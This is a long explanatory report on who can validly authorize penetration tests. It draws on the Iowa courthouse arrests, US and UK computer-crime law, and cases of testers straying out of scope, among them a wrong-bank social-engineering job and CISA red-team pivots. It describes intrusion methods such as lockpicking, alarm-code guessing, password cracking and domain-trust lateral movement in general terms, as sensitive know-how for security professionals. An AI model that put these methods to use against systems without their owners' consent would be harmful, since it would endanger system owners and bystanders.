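This evidence seriously weakens the claim that the sheriff alone controlled the courthouse, but it is weaker evidence that the testers had permission to enter. A court's power to ban guns in a hallway doesn't necessarily let it authorize strangers to open the front door at night, and the 2008 order left the sheriff to carry it out. If control was shared, the county should also have had a say.

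The Iowa Supreme Court hired a law firm, Faegre Baker Daniels, to investigate, as the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation* announced. Two former federal prosecutors led the investigation and reported in October 2019. According to the Associated Press (2019), they found that court officials appeared to have authority over security in the parts of a county courthouse that the courts oversee, but that it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. They also found it unclear whether court officials could grant after-hours access, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. Both doubts applied to DeMercurio and Wynn, who had come in by an outer door in the middle of the night.

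The investigation had limits. One of the parties to the dispute paid for it, the lawyers' point of contact was the chief justice's legal counsel, and the Dallas County Attorney's office gave them no information. But their finding on the question of authority is more credible because it did not favour their client.

Coalfire's chief executive, McAndrew, largely conceded the point. He told KrebsOnSecurity that anyone testing a courthouse for a court system would assume the courts had jurisdiction over it. Some of the property turned out to belong to the state and some to the county, and he said Coalfire "didn't understand the nuances". If the court officials are right about 2015, someone at Coalfire had known about them before. Even if the testers acted in good faith, the county had not consented to the test.

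### What did the text mean?

The permitted testing hours caused the most argument. Court officials told the senators that any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed their approval and that they knew of no request for it. DeMercurio and Wynn claim the client specifically asked them to concentrate on covert entry after hours. They recall going through every attack scenario with the officials, using floor plans for each building, in a two-hour phone call that nobody recorded.

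Different sections of the rules of engagement support different sides. Leonard relied on the 6 p.m. limit and, Goodin reported, was unaware of the words "day and evening" until Goodin pointed them out. In their filing, the testers read those words as covering 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. Mountain time, which stretches "evening" until dawn. They could have made a narrower argument based on when Wright reached the courthouse. It was 12:31 a.m. in Iowa but 11:31 p.m. Mountain time, which some people would still call evening.

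The email of 10 September is better evidence for the testers than anything in the rules. They say the man who sent it to congratulate them had found their business card on his desk that morning, so he had reason to think they had been in the building overnight, and he did not object. His email is hard to reconcile with what court officials told the senators in October, that they had only recently discovered the after-hours entry to the Judicial Branch Building. But the email was about a state building, and a court employee who was happy to have testers there at night may never have considered whether they would enter a county one.

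The parties also disagreed about the method of entry. Leonard considered opening a door with a tool to be forcing it, which the letter prohibited. But the same set of papers permitted lockpicking, and Leonard knew of no damage to the doors. If slipping a latch counts as forcing, the permission to pick locks seems to have little purpose. The court officials said they had expected the testers to enter the building in some ordinary way, then use lockpicks on locked rooms with sensitive data in areas under the courts' control. The published terms do not seem to limit lockpicking in that way. The testers' interpretation fits the wording better, even if the officials are truthful about what they intended.

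The testers' defense is weaker on the alarm. Leonard accused them of trying to turn it off, which Coalfire vehemently denied. According to the testers' filing, Leonard could not point to any evidence when asked, and they had tripped the alarm on purpose. McAndrew had already given the same explanation in 2019, saying they wanted to time the police response, according to Techdirt's *CEO Security Company Behind Unorthodox Penetration Tests Wants to Know Why* (2019). But in Dark Reading in 2020, the two testers said they used the seconds before the alarm sounded to try the system's default code and some easily guessed combinations. They called this a normal check of the passcode's strength.

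If one of the testers' guesses at the alarm code had been right, the alarm would presumably have stayed silent and no police would have come. The rules seem not to have defined "subverting" an alarm, so it is unclear whether guessing the code counted as subverting it or only testing it, and a careful tester would have asked beforehand. Subverting the alarm is also the only forbidden action for which the testers' own account gives some evidence.

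Faegre Baker Daniels concluded that the contract language was ambiguous and that the courts had managed and supervised the testing poorly. The lawyers found no deception or ill intent on either side. The client and Coalfire had already said much the same. In its statement of 18 September, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019), State Court Administration blamed "different interpretations of the scope of the agreement" and apologized to the sheriffs and supervisors of both counties.

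### Who had been told?

Because Headlee answered "no", the people who guarded the buildings were not told about the test. McAndrew pointed out that the client, which did not want Coalfire to alert the police, could have alerted them itself but never did. Polk County's sheriff learned of the entry to his courthouse when Leonard phoned him on 11 September. The sheriff told the senators that his investigation had found physical damage there. The county then removed the testers' device from its network.

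The State Patrol, which guards the Judicial Branch Building, had not been informed either. A lieutenant testified that he heard about the test there several days later. DeMercurio and Wynn claim that a trooper found them during the test, checked their authorization and let them continue. The trooper may never have reported this.

Leonard told senators in October that his deputies could have killed two people in the courthouse. Polk County's sheriff and the State Patrol lieutenant described the same risk, so the claim doesn't rest only on the word of the man who had jailed the testers. Officers who respond to an alarm at night assume a crime may be in progress, and in Polk County they go inside. In Adel the access cards failed, and the officers first met the testers at a door, where they could see the testers' hands. The lawyers from Faegre Baker Daniels found that both the courts and Coalfire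 had overlooked the danger of keeping the police uninformed, and they questioned the decision to run the test on the anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

Secrecy by itself did not put the testers in jail. The deputies had no warning, but they worked out who the men were within a quarter of an hour, using the letter and one phone call. This did not change Leonard's mind, because he disputed the client's right to send them. If someone had told him about the test in advance, he would very probably have raised his objection about ownership then, and the courts could have asked the county for consent or dropped the building from the test. The law firm took a similar view when it called the failure to consider the counties the greatest problem.

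Telling the sheriff about the test would not necessarily have spoiled it. He could have kept it from his deputies, much as CISA's trusted agents kept what they knew from the defenders in that test, and the client would still have learned how quickly the police came.

### The chief justice's order

Chief Justice Mark Cady visited Dallas County and apologized to Leonard soon after the arrest, and on 4 October he took full responsibility before the Senate committee. On 10 October, the day the law firm's report came out, he ordered new rules for testing. A lawyer must review every information security contract. The state court administrator must personally approve penetration tests, with input from building security and sheriffs. Contracts must distinguish "physical testing" from "penetration testing", which the Coalfire contract had combined as "physical penetration test". The order also bans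 physical break-ins and any entry to courthouses outside business hours.

Most of this fits what went wrong. A lawyer who read all the rules of engagement would probably have noticed that they gave two different sets of hours, and the sheriff, if his input had been required, would have raised the question of who owned the building.

The ban goes further, and DeMercurio and Wynn object to it. In their 2026 statement they argue that Iowa gave up the only kind of testing that had exposed serious weaknesses, and that officials ignored the findings and concentrated on calming a political controversy. They have an interest because they sell such tests, but their example is strong. By their account, the alarms at the three other buildings never called the police, and a tester who may enter only in business hours is unlikely to find that out. The courts could have kept night tests and required the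 county's written consent for each one. Cady chose a rule that is much easier to enforce, in the week after senators accused his staff of hiring people to commit crimes.

### What the testing firms changed

McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity in January 2020 that Coalfire would probably insist on informing the police before testing public bodies. The company was also reconsidering when a lawyer should check who has authority to approve what. Until then, it had accepted a list of internet addresses to test from a client's head of security as enough authorization.

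By August 2020 DeMercurio and Wynn were pressing Coalfire to bring in lawyers before it agreed to a sale. Coalfire was considering replacing some of the physical tests most likely to cause legal trouble. The two men also advised other testers to record planning calls and to check that their employer would protect them personally, because the county had charged them and not Coalfire. Most of these were plans described in interviews, and it is not clear how far Coalfire carried them out.

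Chris Nickerson, who founded the testing company LARES Consulting, blamed poor planning and contract management for putting testers in harm's way. He said the testing company has to educate the client, who has usually never thought about questions such as whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree to the test. He complained that experienced testers knew to ask this but had never written it down for newcomers. McAndrew agreed that the industry had no standard for the legal side of this work.

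David Kennedy, the founder of TrustedSec, another American testing company, supported the two men in Kennedy (2019), *A Message of Support*, the day after the county reduced the charges. TrustedSec then published its *Physical Security Assessment Documentation*, which it had prepared with an outside law firm because of the Iowa arrests. The documents include an authorization letter, model clauses for a statement of work and a master agreement, and a page of advice. Anyone may use, change or sell them.

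Several pieces of the advice match a particular mistake in Iowa:

| TrustedSec's advice | What happened in Iowa |
|---|---|
| Make sure the client owns the building; in a shared one, the owner signs too | The county owned the courthouse and signed nothing |
| Have an officer of the organisation sign, as IT staff and directors may lack authority | The IT director and an IT manager were among the three signers |
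| State which methods are acceptable, such as lockpicking | The rules allowed lockpicking and barred forced doors |
| Keep to any agreed hours | The rules gave two versions of the hours |
| Consider telling the police, if the client accepts this | The client refused |
| Check the contact details before the test | By one account, a contact did not answer |

The line about ownership would have mattered most in Adel. TrustedSec's advice on signatures is useful but would not have helped much there, because even a letter signed by the state court administrator would have lacked the county's approval. TrustedSec also recommends that a notary confirm the signer's identity. That would have addressed the reason Leonard gave in his deposition, that he doubted the people on the letter worked for the state, but not what he told the testers on the courthouse steps.

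## When is a signed permission not valid permission?

The authorization letter in Iowa carried three genuine signatures, but the county owned the courthouse and none of the signers worked for it. Permission is valid only if the person who gives it controls what the testers will attack. Control over a computer can be even more divided. The booking page of the fictional Marsh Lane Clinics, for example, runs on a supplier's server. Marsh Lane decides who may see its appointments, and the supplier decides which programs run on the server. If the supplier rents the server, a hosting company controls the physical machine and the network around it. One test of the booking page can then affect all three organizations.

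| What the testers want to attack | What the client can usually permit | Who else may have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| An office in a rented building | Entry to its own rooms | The landlord, for the lobby, shared doors and alarm |
| A website on a rented server | Attacks on its own site and data | The hosting company, for the machine and its network |
| Software that a supplier runs | Use of the client's own accounts | The supplier, and perhaps its hosting company |
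| Employees, by email in another organisation's name | Messages to its own staff | The organisation whose name the testers borrow |

Contracts can widen or narrow what a client has the right to authorize. A lease may give the tenant full control of the front door, while a supplier's terms may forbid customers to test even their own accounts. The signer also needs the authority to act for the client. Even if a clinic fully controls its payroll server, it may not be bound by the signature of a technician who had no authority to order a test.

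### What American law counts as unauthorized

The main American law on computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, summarizes the law's central offence in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* as intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer. In practice, nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected.

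The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not define "authorization" or list who can give it. Andrew Crocker, an EFF lawyer, said this had created "a lot of headaches" for courts (Bradbury, 2022, *Hacking the CFAA*). Testers who honestly believed a client's letter can argue that they did not "intentionally" access a computer without authorization, but they may have to make that argument after an arrest.

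The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. Six of the nine justices held that this did not violate the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though he had broken his department's rules about the purpose of a search. Under the majority's reading, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them.

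A tester who uses a valid login an hour after the agreed time is in a position somewhat like Van Buren's, but one who opens a database on the exclusion list may not be. In a footnote, the Van Buren majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers, such as a password, put an area off limits or whether a contract can too. An exclusion list is a contractual limit, and often nothing in the network enforces it. So it remains open whether a tester who ignores the list commits a federal crime or only breaks a contract.

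Nobody disputed that the police had given Van Buren his login, so his case did not settle whose permission counts. That question came up in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook wrote to the company telling it to stop, and a federal appeals court held that the users' consent was not enough from then on. A testing firm that uses a client's account to probe a supplier's service could face the same argument if the supplier objects.

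### The British consent test

British law is clearer about who can consent. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer do anything with the intention of getting access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. Section 17, in the part of the Act headed *Miscellaneous and general*, defines unauthorised access by two conditions that must both hold:

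- The person is not entitled to control access of that kind to the program or data.
- The person does not have consent from anyone who is entitled to control it.

The definition concerns the program or data and does not mention who owns the machine. Marsh Lane's chief information officer can probably consent to testers reading the clinic's own appointments on the supplier's server, but not another clinic's appointments on the same server. In *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019), Katharina Sommer of NCC Group, a British security company, says that anyone without permission from "the person who owns the thing" is breaking the law. This is a safe rule of thumb, but a server's owner may have no right to let anyone read customers' data on it.

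The Act has a separate test for acts that could impair a computer, for example by crashing it. Consent must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act is allowed. Marsh Lane's consent to reading its records would not cover an attack that might bring down the supplier's server, even if the testers attacked it only through the clinic's own page.

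The section 1 offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, so testers who trust an invalid letter can gain unauthorised access without committing it. That protection weakens once someone raises a doubt. If the supplier phones to say that the server isn't the client's, a tester who carries on can hardly claim not to have known.

### A port scan that reached another contractor

Scott Moulton, who ran a small network company, maintained the emergency 911 system of Cherokee County, Georgia. In December 1999, while preparing to connect it to a local police department, he ran a port scan to check the security of the networks involved. A port scan sends short requests to a machine to find out which services answer. His scan also reached a county web server that belonged to another contractor, VC3, which noticed it and reported it to the police. Several weeks later the Georgia Bureau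 of Investigation arrested Moulton, according to The Register.

While he still faced state criminal charges, Moulton sued VC3 in federal court in February 2000 for making false accusations against him. VC3 countersued under a part of the CFAA that let victims of an attack claim compensation for damage of at least $5,000. The company acknowledged that the scan had done no direct harm, but argued that the time its staff had spent investigating counted as damage.

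Judge Thomas Thrash rejected both claims on 6 November 2000. He held that what VC3 had told the police was privileged, so Moulton could not sue over it. According to Samson's *Scott Moulton and Network Installation Computer Services, Inc. v. VC3*, he also held that neither the port scan nor a throughput test, which measures how much traffic a connection can carry, violated the CFAA or Georgia's computer crime law.

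The case does not prove that port scanning is legal. One trial judge decided a civil dispute between two companies, and VC3's federal claim failed because the scan had not impaired its server. The judge did not rule that Moulton's contract with the county allowed him to scan a machine that VC3 owned. VC3's argument about its staff's time would also be stronger today, because in 2001 Congress defined "loss" under the CFAA to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence.

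Moulton and VC3 were both contractors for the same county, and the server Moulton scanned held the county's website. A tester could easily have assumed that the county's permission covered everything with the county's name on it. VC3 might not have objected if Moulton had phoned before the scan, and the call would have taken him little effort.

### Password cracking at Intel

Randal Schwartz had a contract with the company whose passwords he cracked. The Oregon Court of Appeals' decision in *State v. Schwartz* (2001) describes his case in detail, but it presents the facts in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeal courts do after a jury convicts.

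Schwartz worked for Intel as an independent contractor, for a time in its Supercomputer Systems Division. He left that division in the spring of 1992 after a disagreement with a systems administrator and moved to another part of Intel. Intel disabled his passwords on the division's machines but overlooked one, on a computer called Brillig.

In 1993 a network programmer told Schwartz twice to change or stop "gate" programs that let people outside Intel reach its computers. Schwartz eventually moved his gate program to a computer called Brillig. That autumn he downloaded a password-guessing program called Crack and ran it on password files from several Intel machines. It found the password of an authorized Brillig user. He logged in with it, although he knew he had no authority to do so, and copied the division's entire password file. Crack then found the passwords of more than 35 people, including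 the division's general manager.

Schwartz apparently hoped to win back respect by showing that security had declined since he left. But he realised he had, in his words, "stepped out of my bounds", and told nobody what he had found. After teaching a class in California, he ran Crack again on a faster machine, where an administrator noticed it on 28 October. Intel's staff decided to contact the police the next day.

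A jury convicted him of three computer crimes under Oregon law. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, his sentence in 1995 included five years of probation, 480 hours of community service and $68,000 in restitution to Intel, and by the end of that year his legal bill exceeded $170,000.

On appeal, Schwartz argued that "without authorization" was too vague because the statute does not specify what kind of authorization is needed or who must give it. The prosecutors replied that authorization has to come from the person in control of the computer. The judges upheld the convictions on a narrower ground, holding that people can be reasonably certain they are breaking the law if they do something to a computer against the owner company's policy and have not asked for an exception. Schwartz had admitted that the gate programs were against Intel's policy.

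He also argued that he had stolen nothing, since Intel and its users still had their passwords. The court held that copying a password can count as taking it. It sent back only the restitution order, because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence on whether Intel had needed to spend $8,779.45 on outside lawyers. A court set the conviction aside in February 2007.

Schwartz is a weak example of an innocent tester whom the law punished. According to techpartner.news' *Intel hacker has charges quashed after 12 years*, he told police he wanted many passwords so he could continue if Intel caught him and shut him down. A tester working for Intel would have had no reason to prepare for that. The Oregon Supreme Court later read the state's computer crime law more narrowly and cleared an employee named Nascimento. EFF reports that there was no evidence she had bypassed security measures, misused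 a colleague's password or accessed protected data. According to the appeal court, Schwartz had done all three.

His case still matters to professional testers because his contract did not cover what he tested. Intel was paying him for technical work, and his old account on Brillig still worked, but neither gave him permission to test the passwords of a division he had left. Even a letter from his new manager would have been doubtful permission unless that manager also had authority over the supercomputer division's machines.

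### What has changed in the law since

On 19 May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Bradbury describes good faith under the policy as accessing a computer to test, investigate or correct security flaws without harming individuals or the public, and using the results primarily to make the device safer. A hired tester with a defective permission letter would often meet this description. Cathy Gellis, a lawyer who advises on technology policy, called the policy a step in the right direction but noted that it doesn't change the statute.

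The policy would have done little for the testers and contractors who got into trouble, because it applies to federal prosecutors and doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. Schwartz faced charges under Oregon law, Moulton under Georgia law, and DeMercurio and Wynn under Iowa law. VC3's claim was a private lawsuit. The policy does make a federal charge over an honest mistake about ownership much less likely.

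The UK government committed in December 2025 to reforming the Computer Misuse Act, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). The 2026 King's Speech then placed the reform in a National Security Bill, as Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported. The CyberUp campaign wants a legal defence for professionals if the benefits of their work outweighed the harm, they took reasonable steps to limit the risk and they acted with proper intent.

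The consent test appears unchanged. In late June 2026 the official page for *Computer Misuse Act 1990, Section 17* showed no outstanding amendments. The National Security (State Threats) Bill became law on 8 July, but the statement by the security service MI5 (2026) welcoming it concerns powers against hostile states and their proxies and does not mention the Computer Misuse Act. The statement therefore gives little reason to think the law has changed for testers.

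Computer Weekly reports that a 2025 Portuguese decree makes allowances for security work that is done without explicit permission or unexpectedly goes too far. Researchers escape punishment if they act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, avoid harmful methods such as installing malware, and delete any data within 10 days of the fix. These conditions would fit a tester who strays onto a supplier's server and stops, but not a red team that installs its own remote-access program there, even if it believed the client owned the machine.

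### When testers borrow a name

Testers can also need permission from an organisation whose computers they never touch. In February 2014, as a phishing test, a US Army combat commander sent his staff an email warning of a security breach in their federal retirement plan and urging them to log in and check their accounts. Federal News Network reported that the message went to about 100 Army employees. The commander was "acting on his own authority", according to The Washington Post's *Army pleased its fake phishing got no bites* (2014).

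The email used the name of the Thrift Savings Plan, which had about 4.5 million accounts for federal workers and military personnel. Recipients took the warning seriously and forwarded it to colleagues and friends. It reached thousands of people across the government, including staff of the FBI, the Labor Department and the border agency, according to the Post's story, quoted in the NNSquad mailing-list post *Gone phishing*. Worried savers flooded the plan with phone calls.

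The government took a long time to find the sender. Nextgov's *It Took Feds 13 Days to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax* (2014) reports that the Pentagon spent 11 to 24 February trying to confirm that the Army was responsible. The Post wrote of nearly three weeks, possibly because it counted from a different day. The commander evidently had not told the people who would have to investigate.

The commander may well have had the right to test his own staff, although the Post's words suggest nobody above him had approved it. But he had no right to put the retirement plan's reputation at risk. Greg Long, the plan's executive director, told Defense One (*Out-of-control Army phishing test results in new guidelines*, 2014) that he could see how the test served the Defense Department, but that anything that made savers doubt their accounts were safe damaged the plan's interests. The plan wrote to the Pentagon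 that it was "very dismayed", according to i360Gov's *Don't phish in our pond, TSP tells Pentagon*.

The officials decided not to discipline the commander, and the Pentagon responded with new guidelines. During the search for the sender, one official had proposed telling agencies, through two government-wide technology councils, not to use the plan's name in their exercises. That rule is sensible, but it would protect only the plan, and testers can imitate other organisations. In 2018, for example, a phishing test for Michigan Democrats imitated the login page of their national party's voter database.

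A tester can avoid the problem by inventing a company, but this makes the exercise less realistic because criminals prefer names that people already trust. If the client insists on a real name, the owner of that name should agree beforehand and know whom to call when people ask about the message. The message also needs a technical limit, such as a link that works only for the intended recipients, since the testers can't stop people from forwarding it.

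### Checking who controls the target

A testing company can ask the client to prove control of a website before the test, for instance by adding a code from the testers to the site or to the domain's public records. This takes a few minutes and catches most typing errors, but it proves only that someone has technical access. Schwartz could probably have passed such a check on Brillig, because Intel had forgotten to close his account. A code in the domain's records doesn't even prove access to the server. Marsh Lane could add one to the records for booking.marshlane.example at any time, although that name points to its supplier's machine.

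A deed or land register can identify a building's owner, and a lease usually shows which parts the tenant controls. These documents may not show who runs the alarm or guards the doors, so the testers still have to ask.

Supplier consent covers the part of a system that the client does not control. Marsh Lane's supplier would have to name the server, the dates and the permitted methods in writing, and confirm that its own hosting company agrees. The best time to get this promise is when the client buys the service, before the supplier has a reason to refuse. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to include cooperation with certain advanced tests in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical functions. However, a supplier that knows the date can watch more closely or repair weaknesses just before the test, and a small client may have too little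 bargaining power to get any promise.

In many testing contracts, the client promises that it has the right to permit the test. If that promise is false, the testing company may be able to recover its legal costs from the client. But the promise does not create the missing consent, and it does not bind a supplier or a sheriff who never signed the contract.

### Cloud providers' testing rules

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have too many cloud customers to negotiate a letter for every test, so they publish standing rules that let customers test much of what they run in the cloud without asking first. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval in 2017. Amazon lists the services its customers may test, and Google requires customers to make sure a test affects only their own projects.

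The permission covers only part of the provider's system. Amazon does not let customers test the infrastructure beneath their rented machines. Microsoft forbids testers from accessing other customers' data or sending phishing emails to its employees. Both companies restrict denial-of-service tests because the traffic could affect other customers.

These rules remove a lot of paperwork, but they apply between the provider and its own customer. If Marsh Lane's booking supplier rents its server from Amazon, Amazon's customer is the supplier, so the clinic's testers can't rely on Amazon's rules until the supplier has agreed. A company that sells finished software over the internet may also have much stricter rules than the cloud provider that hosts that software.

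A cloud provider can assign an address to a new customer after the old one gives it up, so a list that was accurate when the client signed it may include a stranger's machine two weeks later. Testers can reduce this risk by having the client export a fresh list on the morning of the test, or by identifying machines through the client's cloud account instead of their addresses. If the client gives up a machine that afternoon, the testers need to hear about it before they scan again.

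### What a lawyer can check

Legal review is most useful for questions that technical staff tend to skip: whether the signer can bind the client, whether a lease or supplier contract bars testing, and which state's or country's law applies. Moulton's case shows why the last question matters even for a remote test, since VC3 relied on both federal and Georgia law. If a British client has a server in Oregon, a letter that meets section 17 might not satisfy an American prosecutor.

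A lawyer depends on the facts the client and testers supply. If the network diagram omits the booking supplier, the lawyer has no reason to ask for its contract. Some tests never reach a lawyer. Schwartz had no written permission for anyone to review, and the Army commander seems to have seen no need for outside approval. A rule requiring legal review of every test therefore has to reach managers who see sending their own staff a fake email as an ordinary part of running a unit.

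## How do testers reach systems that nobody agreed to test?

Even with valid permission from a client, testers can end up in a system whose owner never agreed to the test. Some attack an address or building that doesn't belong to the client. Others start on an in-scope machine and follow a connection into someone else's network. Checking ownership before the test can catch many wrong targets, but testers often discover the connections only once they are inside.

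### Addresses that belong to someone else

*Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), warns that a machine testers have broken into may turn out to belong to a hospital or a government agency. It advises testers to confirm beforehand that the client owns every target.

A typing error in an address range can put someone else's systems in scope, and a quick check can miss it. The fictional Marsh Lane Clinics holds the 256 addresses of 203.0.113.0/24. If someone types /23 instead, the scope doubles to 512 addresses, and the extra 256 belong to whoever holds the neighbouring block. A tester who looks up only the clinic's website in a public register finds Marsh Lane's name and may conclude that the whole range is right. Looking up the first and last addresses in the range would expose the mistake.

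Some lists of in-scope addresses are too long to check by hand. CISA's testers had more than three million external addresses in scope when they attacked a large infrastructure operator in 2022, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening*. A program can compare such a list with the address registers, but a register may name only the cloud company that holds a block of addresses, not the customer currently using one of them.

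In the same test, the operator's own records included addresses that anyone could rent. On an administrator's workstation, the testers found a network diagram that listed the "trusted" addresses of the operator's cloud systems as a public /16 block, which contains 65,536 addresses (CISA, 2023). The testers requested an address from the same cloud provider and got one inside the block. A client that copied this block into a scope could send testers against thousands of machines belonging to other companies.

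Domain names cause a similar problem. If Marsh Lane gives up a rented server but forgets to delete the name that points to it, the name still falls under the wildcard in the scope after the server's address passes to another customer.

Other clients supply no list. The trade magazine Automation World followed a red team that specialised in industrial plants and often received only the client's name, then worked out the domain names and address ranges itself. This is realistic, but it makes the testers responsible for deciding what the client owns. PTES advises them to explain the legal risk to the client and agree on explicit ranges. The testers could still do the research first and have a trusted agent confirm their list before they attack, without alerting the defenders.

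The industrial team also had to guess about buildings. It picked an office building outside one plant's fence because cables ran from there into the plant. Two testers walked past an unstaffed security desk and hid a wireless device in a printer room. The device connected them to the plant's network, as they had guessed it would, but cables don't show who owns or leases a building, and the magazine does not mention how the team settled that.

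With shared hosting, many small websites run on one machine with one address, and the server uses the name in each request to choose which site to show. If Marsh Lane moved its website to such a machine, a tester who scanned the address would be scanning a server that other sites also use. A flaw in the clinic's pages might also expose the other sites' files. Moulton's scan in Georgia reached another contractor's machine because that machine hosted the county's website.

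The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) calls the mixing of different organisations' data the biggest issue in testing cloud services. It calls for the provider's permission and a direct security contact there, in case a flaw affects other customers. On a shared web server, PTES would limit the test to flaws in the website, and the client should know that the underlying machine remains untested.

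### The wrong bank in Beirut

Jayson Street, an American security consultant, tests whether strangers can talk their way to an organisation's computers. He said on Jack Rhysider's podcast, Darknet Diaries, that he once ran such a test at a bank in Beirut that had not hired him.

He had nearly made the same mistake on an earlier job in the city. At the door of a branch, he saw a sign in French and Arabic with an arrow. It meant that visitors should press a button, but he thought it directed them to the next door along and headed for the bank beside it. He had already picked out an employee to approach when his driver's insistent honking stopped him.

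A few years later, another Beirut bank hired Street. Employees at the first branch he tested phoned other branches to warn them, so he and the bank's liaison switched to a branch that was not in the plan. The liaison told him to walk to the end of the pavement and go in, and promised to follow two minutes later. Street badly needed a toilet and did not read the name on the building.

Inside, Street told two employees that he worked for Microsoft and plugged a small USB device into their computers. The device typed a harmless message to show that an attacker could have taken control. When a third employee questioned him, he showed a forged email from his client's finance chief. A supervisor read it and told him it was for the bank next door. In the manager's office, Street tried to calm everyone by plugging the device into the manager's computer as well.

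The liaison eventually found Street, but the neighbouring bank still sent him under escort to its head office. Security staff there questioned him for about four hours, as he remembers it, and he spent roughly half that time advising them on their weaknesses. A sticker on the device helped, because the staff could look it up and see that the device was a testing tool. The bank's security director then phoned the man who had hired Street and asked whether the two banks should split the cost. Street learned the next day that the neighbouring bank had closed the branch after he left and wiped its machines.

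Nearly all of this comes from Street. Rhysider says he checked the story as best he could, and Street told The National (2022), an Emirati newspaper, "I did rob the wrong bank". The date is uncertain. Al Bawaba's *Not your typical Lebanese security alert* (2014) describes Street's visit to a Beirut bank that January. This looks like the earlier job, which would mean he robbed the wrong bank a few years later.

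The plan changed in the middle of the test, and Street was given only a spoken direction to the new target. A street number and a photograph of the entrance would probably have prevented the mistake, as would waiting for the liaison, the only person who could prove that the job was genuine. Street carried a forged email to fool employees, but a real authorization letter would not have helped either, because it would have come from the bank next door. His device was harmless, which limited the damage. With a real remote-access program, he would have broken into three of a stranger's computers.

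### From an office network to a gas pipeline

A gas utility once hired a security company to test its office network, and the testers strayed into a part that was directly connected to the system controlling the pipelines. The test locked up that system, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours and its customers lost service. Duggan and three colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describe the incident briefly in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005) and blame the testers for carelessness.

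The paper describes two other accidents caused by ping sweeps, which send a short message to each address on a network to find out which machines answer. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm swung about 180 degrees, although its controller had been in standby mode. The person in the room was standing out of its reach. Another sweep, run to make an inventory of the machines on the network, froze a system in an integrated-circuit factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

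Duggan calls all three cases real but gives no names, dates or sources, so an outsider cannot confirm them or find out what the utility's scope allowed. Only the gas case is described as a penetration test. The sweeps seem to have reached the networks they were meant for, so they aren't examples of testers going out of scope. But they show that a message an office computer handles without trouble can stop a factory, which is why straying into a control network can do so much damage.

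The paper gives several reasons why scans can disrupt control systems. These systems stay in service much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations old and easily overloaded. They run on slow networks that a scan can flood. Their software may contain errors that never matter in daily use but surface when a scanner sends unusual messages.

Duggan therefore recommends methods that send nothing to a working control system. Instead of running a ping sweep, testers can read the tables where network equipment records connected machines, listen to existing traffic, or trace the cables by hand. They can also scan a duplicate of the system. The operators should know about the test, and if someone can run the process by hand, that person should be present.

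These precautions work only if the testers know they have reached a control network. The utility's testers were working on office computers, where a scan is routine. Duggan considers complete separation of the two networks the best protection but concedes it is often impractical, because managers need data from the control system almost immediately. CISA's 2024 advisory describes such a link at another organisation, where CISA's testers reached a database that received readings from control devices and passed them to dashboards for decision-makers.

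The industrial team that Automation World followed had the advantage of expecting a plant network. One member said that once they were connected, they had to be really careful with every step to avoid shutting the plant down. Depending on the rules of engagement, they might stop as soon as they had administrator access.

### What CISA's testers did at the border

Three CISA advisories describe a red team whose access led towards another organisation or an unknown network. None reproduces the rules of engagement, so readers have to infer what the rules allowed from what the team did.

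In the 2022 test, the client's trusted agents named two business servers as targets. While trying to reach them, the testers found a username and password for the software the client used to manage its employees' devices. They tried the login on the software vendor's site, but the site redirected them to a sign-on page that the client controlled, and the attempt failed. CISA does not mention whether the vendor had agreed to the attempt. The client could probably permit the use of its own login, but it could not permit an attack on the vendor's site.

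The testers then gained access to an administrator's workstation without entering the vendor's network. They edited the device-management software's database on the client's own server to give one account more rights, then used that account to install their program on the workstation. Afterwards they restored the account's original permissions. The client learned that an intruder could control its workstations through this software.

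Windows networks can be set to trust each other, which lets users of one log in to the other. In the 2023 test of a federal agency, the testers took over the agency's network, read its list of trusts and found several partner organisations. They copied directory information from one partner and cracked the weak password of an account there, but the account had too few rights to get them onto a machine. That partner's network also trusted a second partner's. CISA reports that the testers used the first partner's credentials to find a highly privileged account at the second, cracked its password, and logged on to a machine there. The agency may never have dealt directly with this second organisation.

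One stated goal of the test was to "identify attack paths to other networks", and logging on to a partner's machine goes beyond that. But both partners were federal civilian bodies, so CISA's legal power to test federal systems probably covered the logon anyway. The advisory does not say whether anyone had told the partners. A hired tester in the same position should stop at the agency's own list of trusts, which showed the connections before anyone sent a request to a partner's computer.

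In the test described in CISA's 2024 advisory, the red team kept its access to the administrators' workstations for several weeks and periodically checked whether anyone had taken one to another network. The team then lost that access, and no one at the client contacted it about the loss. The client had evidently agreed to the plan, but CISA describes some of the sensitive networks as "external to" the one the team had entered and does not say who owned them.

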